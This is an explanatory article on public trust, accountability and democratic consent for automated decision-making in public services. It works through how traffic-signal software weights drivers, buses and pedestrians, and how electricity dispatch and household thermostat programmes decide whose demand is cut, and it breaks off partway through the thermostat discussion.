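# Public trust and democratic consent for automated decision-making in public services

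## What is delegated, and what trust, accountability and consent mean

Automated decision-making in public services is the use of software to make decisions, or to recommend ones that staff normally follow, without a person working through each case. Public bodies and their suppliers use it to time traffic lights, turn down appliances when electricity is short and schedule hospital appointments. Scholars of public administration and political philosophers ask who is accountable for these decisions, and whether the people subject to them have in any sense agreed to them.

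A resident of a large city might encounter three automated systems on a hot weekday in July. At eight in the morning she presses the button at a pedestrian crossing and waits 70 seconds while the signal software keeps the cars moving. At 2.20 she has an outpatient appointment, but the booking software has put two patients into her slot because it predicted that one of them would not come. Both turn up, and she waits half an hour. At five, electricity demand nears supply, and her electricity company's demand programme raises her thermostat setting by two degrees. Her landlord enrolled the flat in the programme before she moved in. She made no decision about any of the three systems and could not name the people who did.

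### Optimisers, objectives and weights

Each of these systems is an optimiser, software that searches for the plan that scores best on a stated goal within stated limits. The goal is written as an objective function, a formula for the quantity to be minimised or maximised, such as the total delay at a junction. The limits, called constraints, are conditions that a plan must meet whatever its score. A weight is the number in the objective function that sets how much one person's or group's gain or loss counts.

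A made-up junction shows how the parts fit together. Twelve drivers and three pedestrians are waiting, and the software can give the next ten seconds of green to one group or the other. Holding the drivers costs 12 × 10 = 120 person-seconds of delay; holding the pedestrians costs 3 × 10 = 30. Suppose the optimiser tries to minimise

cost = (driver weight × drivers' delay) + (pedestrian weight × pedestrians' delay).

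With both weights at 1, the pedestrians wait. With a pedestrian weight of 5, the weighted total is 150 for holding the pedestrians and 120 for holding the drivers, so the drivers wait. The same happens at any pedestrian weight above 4. If a constraint is added that no pedestrian may wait longer than 90 seconds, the pedestrians go as soon as one of them reaches that limit, whatever the weights are.

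Somebody has to choose whether pedestrians get a weight of 1 or 5, because arithmetic can't determine which is right. A formula that counts only vehicles also involves a choice, since it gives pedestrians a weight of zero. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*, a survey study of more than 3,000 people in Germany, describes such design choices as necessarily value-laden and notes how easily an opaque system hides them. Discretion moves to the people who develop and install the software. A public body delegates a decision when it hands it over in this way and remains answerable for it.

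Delegation varies in how much it hands over. Some software only advises. For example, a booking program may propose a slot and leave a clerk to accept or change it. Other software decides unless somebody stops it, as when a thermostat setting rises automatically and the resident can turn it back. A traffic signal decides alone, since no engineer could review each change of light before it happens. Software meant to advise can also end up deciding, without any change to its code. If a clerk with forty callers on hold accepts every proposed slot, the program is in practice making the bookings.

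Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person can review, correct or stop the system's decisions, either one at a time or in groups. For example, a traffic engineer can review a month of red lights and change the signal system's weights, even if they cannot review each light individually.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust in a public service is the willingness to rely on a system or institution without checking it oneself. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify that trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Either can exist without the other, as when drivers distrust a traffic signal that works well or rely without thinking on one that works badly.

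Most philosophers also separate trust from mere reliance. On Richard Holton's account, a person relies on something happening if she plans around the supposition that it will, even if she doubts it. Annette Baier held that someone who trusts can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owner may be disappointed when it breaks but has not been betrayed. In this sense, the resident relies on the signal and can trust only the people behind it. A dead lamp is a nuisance, but if she learns that the city advertised a "balanced" scheme and gave pedestrians a weight of zero, somebody has let her down. Everyday talk of trusting a system doesn't distinguish the two, which becomes a problem when a poll reports a level of trust in "algorithms" without establishing whether respondents meant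 the machine or its owner.

Acceptance is weaker still, because a person accepts a system simply by putting up with it. She may do so because she trusts it, does not care, does not know it exists, or has no alternative. As the German study points out, citizens often cannot opt out of decisions by public authorities. Counting the people who cross at the lights, or who leave the thermostat programme running, therefore measures reliance and acceptance but gives little information about trust.

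In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the common claims that trust has declined, that there ought to be more of it and that somebody should rebuild it. Her objection to the second claim matters most for public services. She argues that more trust is a poor aim because some people do not deserve it. The savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had too much trust. The proper aim is well-placed trust, which means trusting only the trustworthy and requires judging whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable.

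That judgement concerns a particular task. O'Neill says the sensible answer to "Do you trust schoolteachers?" is "To do what?" She might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Likewise, the resident could trust the signal never to show green in two conflicting directions but have no trust in how it shares out delay.

Polls obscure such distinctions. In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill cited a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Those figures record attitudes to whole professions, so they are not evidence that a given doctor deserves trust. For the same reason, a high score for a city's traffic system would not be evidence that the system is good.

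An institution that wants well-placed trust has to give outsiders evidence they can use. O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back any pair of socks without asking why. By making itself vulnerable to customers, the shop gives them a reason to believe it. Systems of accountability should do the same for bodies too large or too technical for most people to judge directly, but O'Neill thinks many fail because they produce reports the public cannot follow and targets that distract staff from their work. Her further claim in 2009, that polls showed trust falling over the decades in which accountability had grown, is shaky, since four years later she found little evidence in the polls of any general decline. Her complaint about unusable evidence does not depend on that claim.

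Competence, honesty and reliability leave something out when we use them to judge optimisers rather than people. Traffic-signal software may work exactly as designed, and the city may be candid about the design, while the weights still heavily favour drivers over pedestrians. Whether a pedestrian should trust the software also depends on what it is set up to achieve, and for whom. O'Neill's 2009 lecture comes closer to covering this because it adds motivation to the list.

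### Accountability

People have used the word "accountability" for almost anything good in government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

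Suppose the clinic's double booking comes before a committee of elected councillors. The hospital is the actor, since software cannot owe anyone an explanation, and the committee is the forum. The hospital's account would cover how often both patients turned up, how long they waited and why managers thought the practice was justified. The councillors would then ask questions, such as which patients end up in the double-booked slots, and reach a judgement. The consequences might be bad publicity or pressure on the managers to stop double booking.

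Bovens argued that accountability requires at least the possibility of consequences, without which the actor is merely supplying information. Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens wrote "consequences" where others write "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress without formal power to punish, and because forums, the bodies that hold actors to account, sometimes reward them.

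Bovens's definition of accountability excludes transparency and consultation, which public bodies often offer instead. A city that publishes its signal code is transparent, but no particular forum has to examine the code and no official has to defend it. A city that consults residents before it buys the system gives them a say beforehand, whereas Bovens's accountability comes afterward. Both may be worth having, and a forum can do little without information, but even complete knowledge of a formula is not an account of it. The German study distinguishes knowing which decision model a system uses from knowing why somebody chose that model and what values guided the choice.

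Contestability means that people can, in practice, challenge a decision and have it changed. A public service can be accountable even when its decisions are not contestable. For example, a hospital may answer fully to its regulator while a patient who wants a different appointment finds nobody with the power to give her one.

### Legitimacy and consent

Legitimacy is the rightfulness of a decision or an authority. Political scientists commonly trace it to results, procedure and the say people have in the decision. The German study applies these three sources to public-sector algorithms, calling them output, throughput and input legitimacy respectively. A signal plan that shortens waits can claim legitimacy from its results. A clinic can claim it from its procedure if it applies the same published booking rules to every patient and explains them on request. A thermostat programme draws legitimacy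 from the say of its households if they voted on its two-degree limit.

Perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people think a decision is rightful, is a separate question, and it is the one surveys can measure. Respondents in the German study were willing to give up transparency and stakeholder involvement for small gains in effectiveness, in both predictive policing and skin-cancer prediction. This is good evidence of what people value when they have to choose between features, but it does not settle what public bodies owe them. The researchers argue that government needs rules to safeguard accountability whatever citizens think.

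Consent is one way of having a say. The political philosopher A. John Simmons treats it as a deliberate, voluntary act whose main purpose is to authorise what somebody else does, according to the summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*. Manson and O'Neill describe it in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* as a way to waive particular obligations, prohibitions and rights. A surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to the operation, but not one who has refused. O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* that for consent to be genuine, the person giving it must not have been coerced or deceived, and should be able to get more information and, where possible, withdraw.

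Consent is also narrower than officials tend to assume. At Alder Hey, an English children's hospital, some parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue protested that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents' objection was logically sound, because a person can agree to an act under one description without agreeing to everything the description entails. By the same reasoning, a customer who signs up to "help balance the grid" has not thereby agreed to a warmer bedroom on the hottest night of the year.

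Express consent is consent that a person declares, by a signature or a raised hand. The landlord gave it for the thermostat, but the tenant did not. Tacit consent is consent that others infer from conduct. Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), held that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even by "barely travelling freely on the highway". But he held that this obligation lasts only as long as the enjoyment and does not make the traveller a member of the society. So even on Locke's terms, the resident who uses the crossing has agreed to stop at a red light, which is much less than authorising the city to count a minute of her time for less than a minute of a driver's. David Hume thought the inference worthless where people cannot realistically leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) traces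 the dispute.

Hypothetical consent is what people would have agreed to if asked under suitable conditions. A traffic department might argue that any reasonable resident would accept a plan that cuts total delay. Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of reasoning, in a line quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". The department's argument may still be a good reason to think the plan is fair, but it cannot show that anyone authorised it.

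Democratic consent means that the people subject to a delegation have authorised it, directly or through their representatives. Unlike a patient's consent to treatment, it also binds those who voted against it. It can be express, as when a council votes on the signal contract and the priorities written into it, or tacit, as when voters re-elect a council that never mentioned the subject.

### Services for everyone and decisions about one person

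Individual consent is unavailable for some services. In *Informed consent and public health*, O'Neill (2004) calls it useless for selecting public health policies, because these have to be uniform for a population. The purity of the water supply, for example, cannot be adjusted to each household's choice. O'Neill's underlying reason is that public health provision is a public good, whereas clinical treatment can be treated as closer to a consumer good. Traffic lights are like the water supply in this respect, because a junction cannot show people different signals depending on whether they approve of the weights used to set the signals.

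A decision on a named person's claim, such as one for housing benefit, involves an applicant, a file and a dated result that she can read and may be able to appeal. The woman at the crossing has none of these. Her 70 seconds were over before she could object, and they resulted from a calculation about everybody at the junction. Reversing the decision afterwards would not help her. She could usefully challenge the pedestrian weight instead, which is a rule for the whole city.

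Courts have met the same difficulty. Casebriefs' *Bi Metallic Co v Colorado* summarises a case in which a property owner complained that it had had no hearing before a 40 per cent increase that affected property throughout Denver. The United States Supreme Court ruled against the owner, reasoning that a rule covering more than a few people cannot practicably give each of them a direct voice. People affected by such a rule have to work through the officials who make it, or through the voters who can remove those officials. Researchers have also run experiments on whether people trust general and individual services differently, but a general service gives its users nothing to appeal against, however they feel about it.

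The thermostat and the clinic fall somewhere in between. O'Neill describes vaccination as a possible hybrid, because it protects a population but British parents may refuse it. Some who refuse rely on the protection that other people's vaccinated children provide. Similarly, a household that leaves the thermostat programme still benefits from the steady supply that its neighbours' warmer rooms help to secure. The clinic gave a slot to a named patient, who can see that decision and perhaps refuse it. But a better slot for her may mean a worse one for somebody else, so a reviewer who looked only at her booking could not tell whether the software had treated her fairly.

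## Traffic signals: how software divides waiting time

Streets that cross cannot both have a green light, so any signal software has to make some people wait. Engineers began using digital computers to control signals in the early 1960s. For the next two decades, most of those computers ran fixed-time plans, which list in advance when each light will turn green during a period such as the morning peak. Staff had to count the traffic and calculate every plan, and the plans became less effective over time. The British government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999) put the loss at about 3% a year.

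Adaptive signal control replaces such plans with software that keeps adjusting the lights to the traffic measured by detectors. The two established systems are SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique), which a British government laboratory began working on in 1973, and SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System), which the government of New South Wales developed in 1975. SCOOT now runs in more than 350 towns and cities, according to the *SCOOT* page of its supplier, TRL Software. SCATS is used at more than 65,000 intersections in 33 countries, according to its *Who We Are* page. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, the traffic engineer Aleksandar Stevanovic estimates that only 4 to 5 per cent of signals in the United States are adaptive.

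### From a detector in the road to a green light

Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) describe the method in detail in *SCOOT*. Wire loops under the road detect vehicles as they enter a street, well before the stop line. The computer uses these readings to build a profile of how arrivals rise and fall over one signal cycle, the time the lights take to go through all their stages once.

The program then predicts the queue. It stores an estimate of the time a car takes to drive from the loop to the stop line. It adds each vehicle that should arrive during red to the back of the queue, and during green it removes vehicles at a preset rate. If one car arrives every four seconds and the light stays red for 40 seconds, ten cars are waiting when it turns green. If cars then leave at one every two seconds, the queue takes another 40 seconds to clear, because ten more arrive in the meantime. Adding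 up the queue length for each second gives the total delay. Here the queue averages five cars over 80 seconds, which makes 400 vehicle-seconds.

SCOOT then uses its predictions to adjust the cycle length, which all the junctions in an area share so that their lights stay in step. Every five minutes, or every two and a half when traffic is building up, it lengthens the cycle if the busiest junction is running above about 90% of capacity and shortens it if there is spare capacity. A longer cycle carries more traffic because the lights change less often, and each change wastes a few seconds. Engineers set the limits, and a typical maximum is 90 to 120 seconds.

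The split is the share of the cycle that each street gets. A few seconds before each change of lights, SCOOT compares making the change on time with making it up to four seconds early or late, and uses whichever option most relieves the most heavily loaded approach. The offset is the lag between green at one junction and green at the next, which determines whether cars released by the first light meet a green at the second. Once per cycle, SCOOT tests shifting the offset a few seconds either way and keeps the timing with the shortest predicted queues on the adjoining streets.

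Predictions go wrong when drivers park or turn off before they reach the lights. The loop provides a check, since a prediction of a short queue is too low if standing cars keep covering the loop. Because the timings change in small steps, a few poor decisions cannot move them far before later decisions make up for them.

The signal-control software SCATS measures traffic at the stop line. *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, an article from the Australian professional body AITPM, describes it as working to equalise the "degree of saturation" on conflicting approaches, meaning the traffic on each as a fraction of the most that could pass during its green time. If a main road carries 900 vehicles an hour and a side street of the same width carries 300, equal saturation gives the main road three times as much green. Both roads are then equally close to capacity, but a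 driver arriving on the side street is much more likely to meet a red light.

### Vehicles or people

For a junction with any number of approaches, the weighted total to be minimised is

cost = sum over all approaches of (weight × number waiting × delay).

SCOOT's performance index, the total that its offset step is designed to reduce, is the plainest example of how software divides waiting time. It counts waiting vehicles, each with a weight of 1. Engineers can add a penalty for each time a vehicle stops, and another for queues that threaten to block the junction behind them.

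To measure how many are waiting, somebody must first decide what to count, such as vehicles or people. Suppose ten seconds of green can go either to 20 cars carrying 24 people, or to four cars and a bus carrying about 45 people in total. The other group waits ten seconds longer.

| Who gets the green | Who waits | Cost in vehicle-seconds | Cost in person-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cars | 4 cars and a bus | 50 | about 450 |
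| 4 cars and a bus | 20 cars | 200 | 240 |

Software that counts vehicles gives the green to the 20 cars, because holding them would add 200 vehicle-seconds of waiting, compared with 50 for holding the group with the bus. If the software counts people instead, the group with the bus gets the green, because holding it would add about 450 person-seconds, compared with 240 for holding the cars.

An engineer could get the second result without counting people by giving the bus a larger weight. Four cars and a bus with a weight of 16 tie with 20 cars, so any weight above 16 sends the bus through first. But a fixed weight doesn't change with the number of passengers. Late in the evening, when the bus carries six people and its group totals about 11, counting people would send the 20 cars through first, while the fixed weight would still send the bus.

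Counting pedestrians can reverse the answer again. Suppose 30 people are waiting to cross in the same direction as the 20 cars and would walk during the cars' green. Holding that side would then delay 54 people, compared with 45 on the other, so a count of everyone at the junction favours the cars. A system that relies only on detector loops in the road would not count the 30 pedestrians.

### Pedestrians, buses and side streets

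The original SCOOT treated pedestrians as a constraint. The time they need to cross helped set the shortest permitted cycle, but their waiting time didn't count in the performance index. The Conversation's *How traffic signals favour cars and discourage walking* describes what usually results. A push button registers that someone is waiting, but a hundred people get the same response as one. A "green wave", which gives cars travelling at 40 km/h a series of green lights, rarely suits people on foot. The article estimates that pedestrians spend about a fifth of their time waiting at intersections.

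Longer signal cycles make pedestrians wait longer. If the cycle lasts C seconds and the walk signal W seconds, someone who arrives at a random time waits (C − W)² ÷ 2C seconds on average. With a ten-second walk signal, that is about 45 seconds in a 110-second cycle and 36 in a 90-second one, about a fifth less. But shorter cycles leave less time for traffic to move because the lights change more often. If each cycle loses ten seconds to changing the lights, the 90-second cycle loses 73 more seconds per hour than the 110-second one, or 2% of the hour.

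Transport for NSW, the state agency that runs Sydney's signals, made this change in the city centre in January 2018. The agency did not publish the results, but the campaign group Better Streets obtained them through a freedom-of-information request. According to the group's report, *Green Lights More Often*, pedestrians' waits fell by at least 18% at every measured site and by up to 40% on some streets, while buses ran as fast as before, or faster, on most streets. The group may have been selective in what it emphasised, but a fall of this size is roughly what the formula predicts.

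Newer detectors can help signal software account for pedestrians. De Kock's *Manly Wharf Trial*, a presentation from the SCATS team, describes a Sydney ferry stop where crowds arrive in surges that the existing signals could not adapt to. Since August 2024, thermal cameras there have measured the crowd, and SCATS lengthens the walk signal or repeats it sooner when a ferry unloads. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* credits the trial with a 34% drop in people stepping out on the flashing red signal. This result comes from one unusual site and concerns safety more than waiting. The state planned a second site, in Parramatta, for 2026. TRL Software's *SCOOT Version History* lists a similar feature among the additions in version 7, a green-man period that depends on the number of pedestrians. A longer green man helps a crowd get across, but it does not by itself give any weight to the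 time the crowd spent waiting.

Buses have done better. SCOOT added bus priority in 1996, and the Traffic Advisory Leaflet reported that this saved each bus 3 to 5 seconds per junction in London trials, and 34 seconds at one Southampton junction in the evening peak. According to *TfL unveils ambitious five-year plan to cut congestion* (2026), 2,080 signals had bus-priority equipment, and Transport for London promised to extend it to all 3,500 signals on bus routes by 2030.

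The software cannot match green time to demand on a side street that has no loop, and Hunt and colleagues observed that loops may not be worth installing on approaches that never carry much traffic. Even with a loop, a formula that only added up delay could hold a lone driver for as long as the main road stayed busy, unless the cycle length were limited. Congestion rules also move waiting between streets. SCOOT favours short streets, where a queue would soon block the junction behind, over longer streets with room to store cars. Traffic managers can also use "gating", which holds vehicles on chosen roads outside a sensitive area. Gating kept the one-way system in Kingston town centre from locking up, but it makes vehicles queue on other roads, where people usually live.

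### Green Light and the measured gains

Google's Green Light, which began in 2023, advises cities on signal timing but does not control any lights. It applies machine learning to driving data from Google Maps to infer a junction's current signal timing, then suggests changes, such as moving a few seconds from one side to the other. City engineers decide whether to make them. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reported about 20 participating cities by July 2026, when Vancouver joined for a pilot that runs to the end of 2027. Google has not charged any of these cities.

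Boston's published results are among the more useful because the city had the analytics company INRIX evaluate the changes. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* covers 114 intersections where engineers had applied Google's advice. In the second phase, delay at the newly retimed intersections fell by 13.5% on average and unnecessary stops by 20%. These averages are more informative than Google's figures for the whole programme, which describe a "potential" for up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions at intersections.

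Any such percentage depends on how bad the old timings were. Hunt and colleagues compared SCOOT with new, carefully optimised fixed-time plans at 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry, and found an average of 12% less vehicle delay. The government leaflet estimated a 20% reduction compared with the outdated plans that most towns had. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, whose own system cut stops in Birmingham, Michigan, by as much as 30%, told Scientific American that he gave that number little weight because the town's old timings were out of date. Newer claims also need caution. TRL Software, which supplies SCOOT, says the current version, 8AI, predicts congestion before it forms and typically cuts delays by 15%. Transport for London forecasts that an upgrade of FUSION, the system it developed with Siemens, will cut delays by up to 14%.

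Green Light's objective is also narrow. Scientific American found that it addressed only how often private vehicles stopped, and that Google had picked test sites without bus lanes, cycle lanes or busy crossings. Seattle reversed one change because it brought no net benefit. In Manchester, engineers often ignored the advice because they had set many lights to favour buses or to keep commuters out of residential streets. Human oversight worked there because the engineers had their own aims and the authority to act on them. A city with fewer staff, or with no policy on buses, would have less reason to reject the advice.

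### Who sets the weights, and whether the choice is technical

The supplier usually makes the first choice by deciding what the software counts. Engineers then tune it. SCOOT's weightings, for example, let a traffic manager favour particular streets or routes, such as those with many buses. Elected politicians tend to be less directly involved. The Mayor of London wants 80% of journeys to be on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, and ERTICO, a European transport-technology network, presents FUSION as "policy-driven" and based on the needs of all road users. But the 80% target does not specify how much weight to give a second of a pedestrian's time at five in the afternoon, so a member of staff or a supplier still has to decide. Sydney's city council has even less influence. According to Better Streets, it has no power to change how signals operate, and a formal request from the Lord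 Mayor, Clover Moore, to extend the shorter cycles across the inner city has gone unmet for years.

Much of this work is technical. Predicting a queue and spotting a faulty loop have right and wrong answers, and once somebody has set the units, weights and limits, engineers are the people to find the best plan. But in the ten-second example, two correct calculations led to opposite decisions, and better traffic measurements would not settle which calculation to use. The Conversation article likewise argues that signal timing involves mathematics, but that its values and priorities make it "the proper subject of public policy".

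Engineers can reasonably reply that hardly anyone is always in the losing queue. A driver held on a side street in the morning may be on the main road that evening, so over a year a system that shortens total delay leaves nearly everyone better off. There is some historical support for this. Hunt and colleagues cite surveys from the 1960s in which savings in time and running costs were likely to repay the cost of computer control within a year.

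The engineers' reply works best for people whose place in the traffic changes often. Someone equally likely to be any of the 69 people in the example should want the plan with the smallest total wait, because it also gives the smallest average wait. But that total has to add up the waits of people rather than vehicles. Holding the 20 cars makes the average wait across the whole junction 3.5 seconds per person, compared with 6.5 seconds for holding the bus group. The engineers' argument is therefore a good reason to optimise, but it does little to justify counting vehicles.

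But not everyone switches between driving and walking. A person who cannot drive and crosses the same main road four times a day never gets the time back as a driver. If the timings add 20 seconds to her wait at each crossing, she loses about eight hours a year. Drivers' gains may also shrink, since Stevanovic warns that the more a city favours cars over other ways of travelling, the more people will drive. However, the Sydney trial suggests that the conflict is sometimes milder than either side assumes, because pedestrians there gained a good deal and most buses lost nothing.

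### What residents think of the sensors

Surveys of residents have mostly covered the detectors rather than how signals divide delay. *Balancing privacy and trust* (Guazzo, Rosati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a stratified sample of 1,920 US residents about video-based traffic sensors. Those who trusted government to run the cameras were more willing to see them in cities generally, but trust made no difference to whether they accepted them in their own area. Privacy concerns reduced acceptance in both cases. *Balancing Privacy and Trust*, a summary by two of the researchers for Dublin City University's TrustLAB, adds that privacy concerns had a much stronger effect locally, and that trust depended most on why people thought the authorities wanted the cameras and whether they thought surveillance was necessary. The researchers suggest that residents resist local cameras because they rarely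 see the benefits and are rarely consulted. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey measured attitudes and did not test whether making the benefits visible or consulting residents would increase acceptance.

Public acceptance also depends on where people live and what the technology is used for. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) surveyed 720 people in China, Europe and the United States about three kinds of road surveillance: conventional, AI-enhanced, and AI-enhanced with public shaming of offenders. Respondents in all three regions liked conventional surveillance best and public shaming least, though Chinese respondents were markedly more accepting of both AI versions. These results are only a rough guide to what people would think of cameras that time green lights, because those cameras serve a different purpose from cameras that catch offenders.

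People may also misjudge what a sensor can reveal. In *The city isn't uploading me to TikTok*, Todt, Kablo and colleagues had 172 participants from a German student panel walk through a mock station turnstile fitted with six kinds of sensor. Participants understood video cameras fairly well but underestimated how much radar, thermal imaging and Wi-Fi signals can reveal about identity, age or gender. Showing some of them live pictures of the data reduced these misunderstandings but did not eliminate them.

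Treating pedestrians fairly at signals can conflict with protecting their privacy. A loop in the road poses little threat to pedestrians' privacy because it cannot detect them. A thermal camera can add them to the count, but researchers have shown that thermal images can identify people, though this doesn't mean the cameras at Manly do so. Residents who keep cameras off their street may unknowingly keep their own waiting time out of the formula too.

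### What a resident can find out, and where she can complain

A resident can time her own wait at a crossing, but it is harder to find out how it compares with other people's. WalkSydney's *Why won't Transport for NSW share SCATS Traffic Signal Phasing Data?* (2025) describes the campaign group's attempt to obtain the times at which Sydney's signals change. The group asked in April 2025, was refused in May, and met the SCATS team in July. In August it narrowed its request to a single weekday, but got the same refusal. Western Australia publishes such data free of charge. *Traffic Signal Volume Data*, from Victoria's Department of Transport and Planning, gives counts for each detector in 15-minute blocks, which show how busy a road is but not how long pedestrians waited. By contrast, Boston parents who fought an optimised school timetable in 2017 could see the new start times.

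A complaint may produce an explanation. In August 2024 a correspondent wrote to Transport for NSW about signals in Green Square, an inner suburb, that delayed pedestrians and cyclists although few cars came through. Transport for NSW (2024) replied that planners had intended the signals for the area's future redevelopment, conceded that they were less efficient at current levels of activity, and noted that a school was due to open nearby in 2025. The reply was civil and informative, but the correspondent could only question the agency and had no means of imposing consequences, which made her at most a weak forum in Bovens's terms.

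A general AI policy might give residents something firmer to cite, but few local governments had published one by May 2023. Yigitcanlar, Corchado Rodriguez and colleagues examined 170 local governments worldwide that used AI and found policies at only 26, about 15%, though the number has probably risen since. In the same team's survey in Australia, Spain and the United States, half of the respondents did not know that their local government used AI, and 68% did not know that it had, or could have, an AI policy. European Union law adds duties for some AI in road traffic, mainly where it serves as a safety component.

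A city may have its best chance to influence the weights before it signs a contract. Vlasova, Gonzalez Jimenez and Haidar argue in *Are AI-driven cities optimizing for the wrong outcomes?* that procurement is a central and neglected point of control, because cities often buy these systems instead of building them. A buyer can ask what the software minimises and whom it leaves out, and can require the supplier to report delays to buses and pedestrians as well as cars. Vancouver took Green Light without competitive bidding, on the ground that it relies on data and models that only Google has. The city can leave on 60 days' notice, which protects the city but gives pedestrians no way to learn what the software counts. Helsinki and Amsterdam keep public registers that list the algorithms in use, the data they draw on and the arrangements for human oversight. An entry for a signal system would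 help pedestrians most if it also gave the weights.

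## Electricity balancing: how software decides whose demand is reduced

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, because the wires store no energy. According to the *Energy Primer*, a handbook from the US energy regulator, power stations produce the electricity for a light bulb at the moment it lights up. Batteries and reservoirs can hold some energy for later, but they too have to release it at the moment somebody uses it. When people draw more power than generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. If it drops too far, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which deepens the shortage and can black out a whole region.

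Operators usually balance the grid by changing supply. When they have no more supply to add, they have to reduce demand, either by cutting off whole districts or by turning down appliances in people's homes.

### The cheapest plan that works

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, starts planning a day ahead. Generating companies offer electricity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough for the forecast demand. Its engineers then check that the chosen plants can keep the system reliable, and schedule more plants if not. On the day, PJM sends plants a new output target every five minutes, and a company that ignores its target may have to pay a penalty.

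The name for this is economic dispatch. The statutory definition, which appears in the *Energy Policy Act of 2005, Section 1234 Economic Dispatch Study Inquiry*, is running power stations at the lowest cost that reliably serves customers, within the limits of the plants and the network. For a single hour, the optimiser has to minimise

cost = sum over all plants of (cost per megawatt-hour × output),

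subject to three constraints:

- total output equals total demand;
- each plant runs between its minimum and maximum output;
- no power line carries more than its limit.

Suppose a region needs 1,000 megawatts (MW) for an hour. A wind farm can supply 300 MW at no fuel cost, a modern gas plant 500 MW at $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and an old gas plant 300 MW at $90 per MWh. The cheapest plan takes everything from the first two and 200 MW from the old plant, for $38,000. If the line from the modern plant can carry only 400 MW, the old plant has to run at full capacity and the cost rises to $43,000.

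Now let demand rise to 1,030 MW. The region is 30 MW short, and no plan satisfies the constraints. Engineers deal with this by allowing the software to leave some demand unserved, at a price:

total cost = generation cost + (assumed cost of a power cut × unserved energy).

Economists call the assumed cost of a power cut the value of lost load, and it determines how much the software will spend to avoid one. Suppose a factory offers to use 30 MW less for an hour at $2,000 per MWh, or $60,000 in all. If the assumed cost is $35,000 per MWh, cutting off 30 MW of demand for that hour counts as a loss of $1.05 million, so the optimiser accepts the factory's offer. If the assumed cost is $1,000 per MWh, the power cut counts as a loss of only $30,000, so the optimiser chooses the power cut.

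Texas uses the higher of those two figures. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid, and its *Reliability Standard* (2024) explains that the state's regulator set $35,000 per MWh for planning, to help judge whether investments in reliability are worth their cost. The figure is based on a customer survey, reported in ERCOT's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), which put the cost of a one-hour cut at $3,964 per MWh for homes, $22,721 for medium and large firms and $666,907 for small firms. Small firms have such a high figure because they use little electricity, so even a moderate loss is large per MWh.

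If we treat these figures as weights, a small firm's electricity counts for 168 times as much as a household's. An optimiser that could switch customers off one at a time would start with the homes. The researchers asked firms what a power cut would cost them, but asked households what they would pay to avoid one. People with little money can't offer much, however badly they need the power. Only 3% of the households invited in areas with competing retailers completed the survey. Texas uses the average across all customers for planning and does not use these weights to choose whom to cut off. Doing so would be a political choice, even though the weights come from economic estimates.

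Real-time prices in Texas have relied on a much lower figure. According to the trade association American Clean Power (2024), prices in the 2024 market design included a surcharge that grew as reserves shrank, based on the assumed cost and probability of a power cut. The maximum was $5,000 per MWh, so a 10% probability would add roughly $500.

Most of this is conventional optimisation and does not need machine learning, which is more useful for forecasting demand, wind and sunshine. In PJM's control rooms, algorithms work out the state of the system within a minute, faster than any person could. Human dispatchers watch around the clock, look two hours ahead and call on reserves when a plant fails. They oversee the system as a whole because they could not recalculate every plant's target by hand.

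### How a thermostat programme works

A household usually joins a thermostat programme through an offer in an app or an email. EnergyHub, an American company, runs such programmes for utilities. Under its terms for one Colorado utility, customers who submit an application authorise the companies involved to collect and exchange their data. Members of that programme get $50 for joining and $25 for each season they complete.

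The utility or retailer then has to predict when electricity will be short. Hledik, Newell and colleagues (2026) show in *An Assessment of ERCOT's Proposed Residential Demand Response Program* why forecast accuracy matters to households. They studied a scheme that would pay Texan retailers for cutting demand in the few hours of greatest strain each season, which ERCOT identifies only afterwards. They assumed that a retailer with a near-perfect forecast would need to reduce demand in 12 summer hours to get full credit for six. With a poor forecast it would need to do so in 60, so its customers would put up with far more warm afternoons for the same credit.

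To reduce demand, the utility notifies the programme company, which changes the settings on thousands of thermostats. Some programmes cool the house beforehand. EnergyHub's Texas programme can raise the setting by up to 4°F (about 2°C) for one to four hours, two to eight times a summer, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Hledik and colleagues estimate the saving at about 1 kilowatt (kW) per home. Some of that demand comes back later, when the air conditioners work harder to cool the rooms again.

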